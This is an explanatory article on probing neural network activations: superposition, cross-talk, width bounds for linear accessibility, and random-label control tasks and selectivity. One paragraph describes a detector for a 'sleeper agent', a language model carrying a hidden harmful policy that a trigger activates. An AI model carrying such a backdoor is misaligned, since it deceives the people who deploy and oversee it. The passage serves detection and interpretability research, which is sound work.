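# Selectivity and Control Baselines for Probing Superposed Representations in Neural Networks

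## Probes, shared neurons and the claims a probe score is asked to support

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network holds at some point inside it. A network turns its input, such as a sentence, into a long list of numbers, and each layer turns that list into a new one. These numbers are called activations, and each position in the list is, loosely speaking, a neuron. A layer of a small language model may have several hundred neurons. The neurons aren't labeled, so researchers use a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to work out from the activations whether a layer carries some property of the sentence.

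Suppose the property is whether the sentence is in French. The researcher collects 10,000 sentences, half of them French, runs each through the network, and stores one layer's activations, h, next to the right answer. The network's own weights stay frozen. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and turns the total into a probability:

p(French) = σ(v · h + b)

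Here v holds one weight per neuron, b is the constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts v and b until the predictions fit the answers on, say, 8,000 of the sentences. The probe's held-out accuracy is the share it gets right of the other 2,000, which are not used in training. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the general form, ŷ = g(Wh + b), which also covers quantities and properties with many values. Some researchers use probes with their own hidden layers, which can also detect nonlinear patterns.

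In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces probing to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Within three years researchers were probing sentence encoders, translation systems and vision models. They took a high score as a sign that the network had learned the property, and often took a low one as a sign that it had not. Hupkes and colleagues, for example, wrote in 2018 that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Belinkov asks whether a probe score of 87.8 is high or low. The answer depends on what the score is compared with and on what the researcher wants to conclude.

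### Feature directions and superposition

A feature is a property of the input whose value the activations encode. Barez and colleagues also require the feature to have a causal effect on what the network does. No probe score could establish a feature in that stricter sense, so the looser definition is more useful for asking what a score shows.

The standard picture of how a layer stores features comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Each feature has a feature direction, a fixed vector that the network adds to its activations when the feature is present, scaled by the feature's value. With d features the activations are

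h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

where fᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ its direction. The best-known illustration is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The picture does not fit everything. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list features with other shapes, such as days of the week arranged in a circle.

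A layer with m neurons has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. If it stores more than m features as directions, some of the directions must overlap, meaning that their inner product is not zero. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. They point out that a high-dimensional space holds an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles, and that features that are rarely present rarely interfere with each other. So a network may gain more from the extra features than it loses to interference.

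There is a more exact definition in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adopt for their survey. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

- every feature's direction has a nonzero inner product with that of at least one other feature in the set;
- a single decoder recovers every feature in the set to within a tolerance ε, so that R²ᵢ ≥ 1 − ε, where R²ᵢ = 1 − E[(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²] / Var(fᵢ) and f̂ᵢ is the decoder's estimate.

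An R² of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the decoder does no better than always guessing the average. The decoder can be of any kind. If a linear decoder is good enough, the feature is in linear superposition; otherwise, it is in non-linear superposition. A layer can therefore store a feature along a direction without the feature being linearly accessible, so a linear probe's failure does not prove that the feature is absent.

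Superposition clearly occurs in small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained. One of these networks represented five rarely active features in two dimensions, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. For large language models, Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis.

### Polysemantic neurons and distributed representations

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. An example that Shi and colleagues use shows why this is different from superposition, although people often treat the two as the same.

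If two neurons represent two features along the directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron's activation becomes 0.71f₁ − 0.71f₂ and the second's becomes 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂, so both neurons now respond to both features. But the inner product of the two directions is still −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so the directions remain orthogonal, and a probe with weights (0.71, 0.71) returns f₁ exactly. Polysemantic neurons on their own do not harm a probe that can use all the neurons, although they matter a good deal to one that can use only a few.

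Superposition produces polysemantic neurons because there are more features than neurons, but it need not spread each feature over many neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the example of 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. This puts 200 features in 100 dimensions, with each feature represented by a single neuron.

Polysemantic neurons are easy to find, but they are weak evidence of superposition. The essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study in which Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. However, Barez and colleagues cite a demonstration that polysemantic neurons can form even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that the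 inputs that most strongly activate a random direction form a coherent pattern about as often as those that most strongly activate a real neuron.

The older term "distributed representation" covers any code that spreads an item over many neurons. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that it conflates two strategies, composition and superposition (plus rotation, which he sets aside as trivial). He compares codes for sixteen objects, each with one of four colours and one of four shapes. A local code uses one neuron per object, so it needs sixteen. A compositional code uses one neuron per colour and one per shape, so it needs eight, two of which are active for any object. A dense code numbers the objects in binary and needs only four, which Olah counts as maximal superposition. The two strategies compete because features that combine freely leave few unused patterns of activity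 in which to store anything else.

A linear probe for "red" succeeds on the local code by putting weight on the four neurons for red objects, although Olah thinks it would be wrong to say that this code has a "red" feature. The activations of the dense code fully determine the colour, but a linear probe will generally fail to detect it unless the numbering happens to group objects of the same colour.

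### What early probing took for granted

Much early probing assumed that each property is encoded in its own small part of the representation, shared with no other property. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) states part of this assumption as the linear subspace hypothesis, which holds that all the information about a concept, such as whether a verb is singular or plural, lies in one linear subspace. The hypothesis allows other information to lie in that subspace too, but researchers have mostly proceeded as if none did. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) observes that probing studies typically train one probe per concept, treat the concepts as independent, and report only accuracy.

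Under superposition, properties do not each have their own patch, so a good score does not guarantee that the probe's weights point along the property's direction, or that deleting that direction would remove that property and no other. In the pentagon, each direction has an inner product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. Deleting one feature's direction therefore removes about 10% of the squared length of each neighbour and about 65% of each of the others. A readout along that direction also picks up cross-talk, a contribution from every other feature present whose direction overlaps with it. Training favours whatever weights best predict the label on the data at hand, so v tends to lean away from features that interfere and towards features that occur together with the target.

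### Three claims

Researchers use probe scores to support three different claims, and with overlapping features the evidence for one can be very poor evidence for another.

**The property can be decoded.** This is the claim a probe score tests most directly. In the French example, the probe scores 97%, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer, but it may have memorised the words in its training set. A control task, which keeps the inputs but gives them random labels, measures how much the probe can memorise. A second control fits the same probe to a network with random weights. Belinkov reports that several studies found a lot of decodable information even in such networks, so the score on a trained network has to be compared with the score on a random one.

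A low score is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues describe linear probes on a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. The probes were only 62 to 75% accurate when classifying whether a square held a black or a white stone. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy reached 99%. The network had been storing the board all along, but the first labels did not match how it did so.

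**The probe's direction is the property's own direction.** The claim is that v points along the French direction wᵢ, rather than along the direction of something that correlates with French in the sample, such as accented letters or talk of Paris. Held-out accuracy cannot establish this, because the held-out sentences come from the same sample and contain the same correlations. The relevant controls are test data in which the other properties vary independently of the target, and measurements of how much the probe's output changes when another property changes but the target does not.

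Barez and colleagues discuss a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built for a "sleeper agent", a language model with a harmful hidden policy that a trigger switches on. The detector used the difference in average activations between, for instance, answering "yes" and answering "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" Its AUROC, the chance that a random triggered input scores above a random untriggered one, was over 99%. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that activations on triggered and untriggered inputs lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. The high score is enough for an alarm, but it is very weak evidence that this particular direction represents an intention to do harm.

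*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) repeats the standard warning that a probe may decode a feature the model doesn't use. Belinkov describes a demonstration by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example. The property was useless for the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the models' activations.

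The control for this claim is an intervention, in which the researcher changes the activations and observes the output. The early results conflict. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust activations, which improved a language model's performance on examples that test agreement. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties that probes could read well and found that performance did not necessarily drop much. The second result does not prove that a property goes unused, since, as Barez and colleagues note, the network may hold another copy of it.

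Park and colleagues (2024) proved something close to an equivalence between the three claims. They used a suitably chosen inner product to unify whether a concept's differences share one subspace, whether a linear probe can measure the concept, and whether adding a vector can change it. But Lee and colleagues point out that the proof covers only a network's last layer, and much probing is done in the middle layers. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a finer scale of six levels, and they state that a higher level need not imply a lower one. For example, a later layer can use a feature that no decoder recovers to the stated tolerance.

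### Three meanings of "selectivity"

The word "selectivity" turns up in all of this work with three unrelated definitions.

Neuron selectivity measures how strongly a single neuron responds to one class of input compared with the rest. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, define it as (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest), where μ_max is the neuron's mean activity for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its mean activity across the other classes. The index runs from 0 to 1, and a neuron that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. The index was a poor guide to a neuron's importance, with a correlation of −0.43 between the index and the damage from removing the neuron in networks trained on CIFAR-10.

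Probe selectivity, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Here, "selectivity" on its own means probe selectivity, and the other two kinds go by their full names.

Intervention selectivity concerns an edit to the activations, and measures how little the edit disturbs properties it was not aimed at. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, train separate validation probes for those other properties and compare their predictions before and after the edit:

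s = 1 − TV(P_after, P_before) / m

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and m is the largest possible distance given P_before. If a validation probe moves from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.3), the distance is 0.2, m is 0.9, and s is 0.78. An edit that does nothing scores a perfect 1, so Canby and colleagues pair the measure with completeness, which measures how thoroughly the edit changed its target. They warn in a footnote that their selectivity is not Hewitt and Liang's. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same formula and also calls the result simply "selectivity".

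The three numbers can support quite different conclusions. In the rotated example above, the second neuron's activation is 0.71 whether only the first feature or only the second is present. Its neuron selectivity between those two cases is therefore 0, but a linear probe on the pair of neurons still recovers both features perfectly.

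## What a linear probe reads when features overlap

To find out what a linear probe's output v · h contains when features overlap, substitute the sum of feature directions for h. Real activations never match that sum exactly, so Shi and colleagues add a residual ξ for whatever the sum leaves out. For a target feature i, this gives

v · h = (v · wᵢ) fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (v · wⱼ) fⱼ + v · ξ

The three terms are the signal, the cross-talk and the residual. We can ignore the constant b because it shifts every output by the same amount. The cross-talk depends on which other features are present, so it changes from input to input even when the target does not. Positive cross-talk can make an absent feature look present, and negative cross-talk can hide a present one.

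The formula contains v · wⱼ, not wᵢ · wⱼ, so overlap between two feature directions does not by itself make a probe mix the features. Suppose w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Ignoring the residual, a probe with v = w₁ returns f₁ + 0.6f₂, but a probe with v = (1, −0.75) returns f₁ exactly, because v · w₂ = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. However, the second probe's weight vector is 25% longer, which can amplify the residual.

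Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a similar example with directions for "cat" and "happy", then a more extreme one in which they add one large vector to every feature direction and a second large vector to every probe. The cosine between any two feature directions can then be about 0.9, and the cosine between a probe and its feature only about 0.1, yet the probes still recover every feature with small error. This only works with long vectors. If all the vectors have length close to 1, accurate probes must point roughly along their features.

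When there are more features than dimensions, no set of linear probes can avoid all cross-talk. Shi and colleagues give a bound for the case where the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and there is no residual. If d features share m dimensions, the total squared error of the probes is at least d − m times the variance of one feature, so the average R² over the features cannot exceed m/d. For the pentagon, which has five features in two dimensions, this limit is 0.4. Probes that use each feature's own direction have an R² of −0.5 there, which is worse than always guessing the feature's average.

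### Two features on one neuron

The smallest example, also from Shi and colleagues, has one neuron and two features. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and their directions are 1 and −1, so

h = f₁ − f₂

The table shows every possible input for p = 0.05, with three ways of reading f₁ from h. A ReLU readout returns h when h is positive and 0 otherwise.

| Features present | Share of inputs | h | Best linear estimate of f₁ | ReLU readout | Is h > 0.5? |
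|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | No |
| Only f₁ | 4.75% | 1 | 0.55 | 1 | Yes |
| Only f₂ | 4.75% | −1 | −0.45 | 0 | No |
| Both | 0.25% | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | No |

The best linear estimate is p + h/2. Its R² is 1/2, because f₁ and f₂ each account for half the variance of h. Making the features rarer does not raise R², because it shrinks the variance of the signal and the cross-talk by the same factor.

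The ReLU readout removes the cross-talk whenever f₂ appears alone. It is wrong only when both features are present, which happens with probability p², so

R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 0.947 at p = 0.05 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear classifier would use the rule h > 0.5. This rule is 99.75% accurate, compared with 95% for always predicting "absent", and its "present" predictions are always correct. But it misses f₁ on every input where f₂ is also present, so its recall on these co-occurrences is zero. Linear regression for the same feature on the same neuron has an R² of 0.5, so the three measures give very different results.

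These numbers are consistent. The linear estimate is 0.45 too low when either f₁ or f₂ appears alone, which lowers R² even though neither error moves the estimate across the threshold. Co-occurrences barely affect accuracy because they make up only 25 of the 10,000 inputs. If a new test set contained f₂ in half of the inputs that contain f₁, overall recall would fall from 95% to 50% with the same network and probe.

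The activation is 0 when both features are present and when neither is, so no decoder, including a more powerful probe, can tell the two cases apart. This loss of information affects only one combination of features.

### A thousand dimensions, a hundred active features

Real layers are much wider and hold many more features, so the cross-talk is a sum of many small contributions. The numbers in this example were calculated from the cross-talk formula, not measured in an experiment.

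Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and stores 100,000 features along random directions of length 1. Each feature is present in 0.1% of inputs, independently of the others, so about 100 are present at a time. A feature has the value 1 when present. The probe uses the target feature's direction, v = wᵢ, and classifies the feature as present if v · h is above 0.5.

The signal is then 1 or 0. Each of the other active features adds the inner product of two random directions, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/1,000. A hundred of them have a total variance of 0.1, so the cross-talk has a standard deviation of about 0.32. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact distribution of such readings for random directions and also finds interference of order √(k/m) for k active features in m dimensions.

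If the cross-talk is roughly normal, the AUROC is about 0.987, and the threshold correctly classifies about 94.3% of inputs that contain the feature and the same share of those that don't. The probe would then be about 94.3% accurate on a balanced test set, and most researchers would rightly take that as good evidence that the layer encodes the feature.

But suppose the probe is then run on 100,000 ordinary inputs, of which 100 contain the feature. It flags 94 of those, along with about 5,700 inputs that do not contain the feature. Its precision, the share of flagged inputs that contain the feature, is about 1.6%. Raising the threshold to 1 increases precision to about 39%, but the probe then misses half of the inputs that contain the feature.

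R² is about 0.01, in line with the ceiling of m/d. A researcher who judged a linear regression by its R² could easily conclude that the feature was absent, even though the same readings rank a random positive input above a random negative one almost 99% of the time.

Training the probe would not help much. With this many random directions, the cross-talk is spread almost evenly over all 1,000 dimensions, so changing v would not avoid much of it. Increasing the width to 4,000 dimensions, however, cuts the false-positive rate at the 0.5 threshold from 5.7% to 0.08% and raises precision to about 56%. The directions in a trained network are not random, so probes trained on one might do better or worse than this.

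### How wide a layer has to be

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a layer needs for linear probes to recover all of its features. They call this kind of recovery linear accessibility, and note that researchers have often treated it as equivalent to storing each feature along a direction.

They set a demanding standard for accessibility. One fixed set of probes must recover every feature to within ε on every possible input with at most k active features, where feature values lie between −1 and 1. They prove that a width proportional to k² log d is enough, and that the width must be at least proportional to

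(k² / log k) · log(d/k)

A width proportional to k log(d/k) is enough if the decoder can be nonlinear. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. The decoder chooses the feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce h. The number of features can grow exponentially with the width for both kinds of decoder, but a linear decoder needs more width than a nonlinear one when many features are active at once.

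The k² comes from the worst case. If every pair of directions has an inner product below ε/k, then k active features produce at most ε of cross-talk. Random directions meet that condition once the width is proportional to k² log d / ε².

The lower bound is harder to prove because probes don't have to point along their features. Garg and colleagues start from the matrix of products v · w. Its rank is at most m, and a low-rank matrix with values near 1 on the diagonal must have some large off-diagonal values. They show that if the layer is too narrow, every sufficiently large group of features contains an interfering pair. They then use a counting argument to show that some probe interferes with at least 2k features. At least k of those features must push the probe's output in the same direction, so an input that contains all k exceeds the error limit.

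Adding a constant and an increasing activation function such as ReLU to each probe does not help asymptotically, since a threshold on the linear output could already separate the same inputs. In the two-feature example, the ReLU readout had a much higher R² than linear regression, but it did not classify any input better than the rule h > 0.5.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies these formulas to a million features with 100 active at once, and estimates that linear recovery needs about 20,000 dimensions and nonlinear recovery about 920. A typical language-model layer with 4,096 dimensions would be wide enough for nonlinear recovery but too narrow for linear recovery.

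Both figures illustrate well how the formulas differ, but they are poor estimates of what a real layer needs because they leave out the constants, which matter a lot. Garg and colleagues' construction of accurate probes includes constants, and with ε = 0.5 it would take about 2.2 million dimensions, more than the one million needed to give each feature its own neuron.

The lower bound does not cover this example either. It requires ε to be greater than √5 · k^{3/2} / √d, which is about 2.2 here, while always guessing 0 is never wrong by more than 1. Garg and colleagues consider the restriction minor because they are mostly interested in k of about log d, but that is about 14 for a million features, and k is 100 in this example. A related theorem covers features that are present or absent and are read with a threshold. Its stated condition, that k is below √d, holds here, but its proof relies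 on a lemma that needs d to be greater than about 4k³, which is four million rather than the one million here.

Finally, the standard covers all the features at once and every possible input, while a researcher with a single probe usually cares about one feature and the inputs that occur in practice. If the feature directions are random and 100 features are active in 4,096 dimensions, a probe with a threshold of 0.5 would be wrong on only about 7 inputs in 10,000.

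### Typical inputs

In September 2026, Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, replaced "every possible input" with a weaker requirement. Fix any set of k active features, draw all the directions at random, and ask that every reading be within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Without noise, it is enough that

m ≥ (2k / ε²) · ln(2d / δ)

The width now grows with k rather than k². In the worst case, the k small contributions all have the same sign, and the cross-talk grows in proportion to k. Random directions give mixed signs, so most of the contributions cancel and the cross-talk grows in proportion to √k. The probability applies to each active set separately, so for any particular choice of directions, some active set may still have large cross-talk.

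For a million features with 100 active, ε = 0.5 and δ = 1%, Vompa's formula gives about 15,300 dimensions. This figure includes the formula's constants, unlike the 20,000, so the improvement is larger than it may look. The formula is also conservative. Li and colleagues derive a sharp threshold for reading every feature correctly on a typical input, which is about 6,900 dimensions here. Their result is for very large numbers of features, so this figure is approximate.

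The figure of 6,900 dimensions assumes a well-chosen cut-off for calling a feature present, here about 0.63. With a cut-off of 0.5, the layer would need about 11,000 dimensions. The higher cut-off is better because cross-talk is about the same for present and absent features, but nearly a million absent features could each produce a false positive, while only 100 present ones could produce a false negative. However, raising the cut-off to reduce false positives across many probes also means missing more of the features that are present.

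The estimate for nonlinear decoding also needs constant factors. Li and colleagues cite a result for typical sparse inputs with no negative values, which gives about 1,840 dimensions instead of 920. For typical inputs, the gap between linear and nonlinear decoding is therefore slightly less than fourfold rather than twentyfold. A layer with 4,096 dimensions still falls between the two, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues' qualitative point holds, but in a much weaker form, because the layer is too narrow for linear decoding by a factor of less than two.

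The softer result assumes that the active features are independent of the directions. Li and colleagues show that, for probes that detect pairs of features, the k² requirement returns if someone may choose the active features after seeing the directions. The features in a sentence are not chosen this way, but they are not random either. Training could arrange the directions so that familiar combinations are easy to read, and Vompa suggests that "Christmas" and "December" may make each other easier to read. The hard inputs would then be unusual combinations such as "Christmas in July". Vompa calls the connection between these guarantees and real language models speculative.

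### Probes on new combinations of features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested unusual combinations using synthetic data for which they knew every feature. They generated feature vectors with a few active values between 0 and 1 and compressed them into fewer dimensions with a random matrix. The task was to predict whether feature 1 was above 0.5.

In the training data, whenever feature 1 was active, the other active features came from the first half of the list. In the test data, feature 1 was always active, and the other active features came only from the second half. Every feature in the test data also appeared in training, but not in those combinations. About half of the test answers should be "yes", so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

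They compared linear probes on the activations with two kinds of method that first try to recover the features:

- A sparse autoencoder learns a set of directions, called a dictionary, and an encoder that turns each activation into a sparse list of latents in a single pass.
- Per-input sparse coding also uses a dictionary, but it has no encoder. For each activation it solves a new optimisation problem, looking for a small set of feature values that reproduces h.

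The researchers gave one version of sparse coding, the "oracle," the true feature directions. It was about 97% accurate on the new combinations for every number of features they tried, from 50 to 10,000, so the compression had not destroyed the information.

Linear probes did much worse on the same activations. With up to 500 features, sparse coding that learned its own dictionary reached 92% on the new combinations, while the linear probe reached 83%. In a separate experiment with 100 features, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions, sparse coding reached 88% and the linear probe 68% once there were at least 1,000 training examples.

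The linear probe's low scores have two plausible causes, which the experiment does not separate. First, with 100 features in 47 dimensions, average R² cannot be much above 0.47 for any set of linear probes. Second, the training data made first-half features useful evidence that feature 1 was active, and that evidence was missing from the test. The oracle avoids both problems because it accounts for all the active features together instead of adding up evidence for one of them.

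Sparse autoencoders were no better than the raw activations, and in the 100-feature experiment they did worse than the linear probe regardless of how much training data they had. Barin-Pacela and colleagues attributed most of the poor performance to the dictionary. When they kept an autoencoder's dictionary but replaced its encoder with per-input sparse coding, the average correlation between recovered and true features stayed at roughly 0.15 to 0.4. Sparse coding with its own learned dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95.

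Sparse coding became less successful as the number of features grew. At 5,000 features, its learned directions had an average cosine of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and at large scale it performed worse than the linear probe. The oracle shows that a much better decoder exists, but it needs the true directions, which nobody has for a real network, where the number of features may be far larger than 5,000. A researcher who gets a low score from a linear probe therefore cannot just rely on the score from sparse coding instead.

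The differences nearly disappear on real language models. The comparison covered eight text-classification datasets, including product reviews, news topics and programming languages. On Pythia-70M, a very small model, mean accuracy was 92.38% for sparse coding with a learned dictionary and 92.21% for both linear probes and sparse autoencoders. On Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding scored 95.79%, linear probes 95.62% and sparse autoencoders 94.63%.

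Sparse coding beat the linear probe by only 0.17 percentage points on each model, so a linear probe seems to lose hardly anything for broad properties like these. But the test texts came from the same distribution as the training texts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues acknowledge that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts. It is still unknown whether linear probes on language models fail on new combinations the way they did on the synthetic data.

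### Why a low score does not show absence

Even a score at chance is compatible with a feature that the activations determine completely. Take one neuron with

h = f₁ − 2f₂

and suppose that each feature is present in half of the inputs and that both are present in 37.5% of them. The average of h is −0.5 when f₁ is present and −0.5 when it is absent, because f₂ tends to appear with f₁ and cancels its effect. A linear regression for f₁ has an R² of 0, and a logistic-regression probe learns a weight of 0 and is 50% accurate. But h is 1 or −1 whenever f₁ is present, and 0 or −2 whenever it is absent. A decoder that checks for 1 or −1 is right every time.

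If the two features occurred independently, R² would be 0.2 on the same neuron. So a score of zero can be a fact about the sample, and trying data in which other features vary independently of the target is worthwhile before looking for a more complicated decoder. (An exact zero does require some correlation. If a feature varies independently of everything else and has a direction of its own, a linear regression with unlimited data always has an R² above 0, though perhaps a tiny one.)

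A feature is absent only if no decoder, linear or otherwise, can predict it from the activations better than a guess that ignores them, so a failed probe is not enough to show absence. By that standard, the R² of 0.01 in the thousand-dimensional example is evidence that the feature is present, provided the test set is large enough to distinguish 0.01 from 0. In the two-feature example, the complete failure on inputs where both features occur is evidence that information is lost, but only for those inputs, and a researcher would have to report recall on them separately to notice it.

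A stronger probe can find a feature that a linear probe missed, but its high scores are harder to trust because it can memorise more.

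## Building a random-label control task and reading its score

A probe memorises when it learns a separate answer for each word instead of a rule that covers them all. For example, if a layer records which word the network is processing, a part-of-speech probe can learn, one word at a time, that "table" is a noun and "green" an adjective. The same words appear in the test sentences, so held-out accuracy can be high even if the layer holds nothing about parts of speech beyond each word's identity.

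Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how well a probe can memorise labels by giving it a second task that it can solve no other way. Their blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, illustrates the problem with a made-up language that has three parts of speech, Q, R and S. A network's own categories do not distinguish R from S, but its activations also reveal which word is which. A probe can therefore learn from its training labels that certain words are R and others S, and score well on a distinction that the network does not make.

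### The procedure

A word type is an entry in the vocabulary, and a word token is one occurrence of it in a text. The recipe for a part-of-speech control task is:

1. For each word type, draw one random label, independently of all the others. Hewitt and Liang drew from 45 tags, each with the frequency it has among the tokens of the real task, so that common tags stay common.
2. Give every token of that type the same random label in both the training and the test data, whatever the context. "Dogs" might become a preposition everywhere.
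3. Train a new probe of the same kind, with the same settings, on the same activations and the new labels.
4. Measure its held-out accuracy and subtract it from the accuracy on the real task, which gives the selectivity.

A probe that memorises the random label of every word type in the training data still performs at chance on types that appear only in the test data. The highest expected control accuracy is therefore the share of test tokens whose type occurs in the training data, plus the remaining share multiplied by chance accuracy. If 95% of test tokens have a type that occurs in training and chance accuracy is 10%, the ceiling is 95.5%.

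Random labels are harder to assign for dependency edge prediction, where the probe has to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. The answer is a position in the sentence, so the set of possible answers changes with the sentence's length. Hewitt and Liang randomly gave each word type one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word, or to the last word.

### The 2019 results

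Hewitt and Liang ran both tasks on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English text. They compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have hidden layers of their own. These are the part-of-speech results on ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
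| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP is 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points better at learning random labels, so its small advantage on the real task could easily come from memorising. The two probes also made different mistakes. The MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", but it often mistook singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company's name, for plural ones. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate signs that a word is plural and that it is a name, which a linear probe is less able to do.

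On dependency edges, a bilinear probe (the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words) scored 89.0 on the real task and 82.4 on the control. An MLP with one hidden layer scored 92.3 and 93.0, so its selectivity was −0.7, meaning it was slightly better at following arbitrary rules than at finding real grammatical links. But with settings chosen for selectivity, an MLP with two hidden layers scored 92.8 on the real task, against 91.0 for the bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax.

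They also tried six ways of restricting a probe. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units worked very well for part-of-speech tagging, as the table shows, and limiting the rank of the linear probe's weight matrix had a similar effect. The right amount of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also helped, especially on dependency edges. Training on fewer sentences raised selectivity on parts of speech but badly hurt accuracy on dependency edges. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular method at the time but did little for MLPs. With 40% dropout, the one-layer MLP's part-of-speech selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1. Early stopping also had little effect on part-of-speech tagging.

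Their last experiment compared ELMo's first two layers. Several earlier studies had found that part-of-speech probes do better on the first layer than on the second, and Hewitt and Liang found the same with a linear probe, whose accuracy was 97.2 on the first and 96.6 on the second. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. They suggested that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer because it is closer to the input, and that the probe uses this as a shortcut. According to the blog post, the result does not confirm this explanation and only reopens the question of which layer represents parts of speech better.

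### Whether control accuracy belongs to the probe

Hewitt and Liang write that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". The labels are random, so no network can have learned them in advance. But control accuracy still depends on the activations as well as the probe, because the probe has to identify "dogs" before it can give "dogs" its random label, and some activations make this easier than others. Subtracting control accuracy therefore does not isolate the network's contribution.

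The layer comparison provides evidence of this. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the linear probe's control scores, which are 71.2 on the first layer and 65.2 on the second. The same probe on the same task scores 75.7 on a version of ELMo with trained word vectors but untrained layers above them. The second layer's selectivity is 5.4 points higher than the first's because its control score is 6.0 points lower, while its score on the real task is 0.6 points lower.

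Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested whether control accuracy depends only on the probe. They ran the same part-of-speech control on GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, and on a copy with all its parameters reset to random values. If only the probe mattered, control accuracy would be the same on both. They compared a linear probe (logistic regression), an MLP and prompting. For prompting, they trained a prefix of 200 artificial tokens that steers the language model into producing the label itself, without a separate classifier.

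| Method | Trained: real | Trained: control | Trained: selectivity | Random: real | Random: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

Control accuracy fell for all three methods. Prompting had the largest drop, from 74.48 to 7.66, but this drop is the least informative because prompting relies on the network itself to perform the task, and a random network can do little. On the real task, prompting the random network scored 13.14, barely above the 12.58 from always guessing the most common tag. The drops of 13 points for logistic regression and 24 for the MLP are better evidence, because these are ordinary probes trained in the same way on both networks.

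Prompting also ranks differently under the two baselines. It has the lowest selectivity on the trained network, which would make it the worst of the three methods. But it learns the least from a random network, which is what Li, Cotterell and Sachan wanted from a good probe.

Training does not always make words easier to recognise. In the ELMo experiment, the untrained layers had the highest control score, perhaps because the word vectors beneath them were trained. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* found that scores on word-type controls hardly changed from the first training step to the last in two Pythia language models. The paper attributes these high scores to how easily word identity can be read from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

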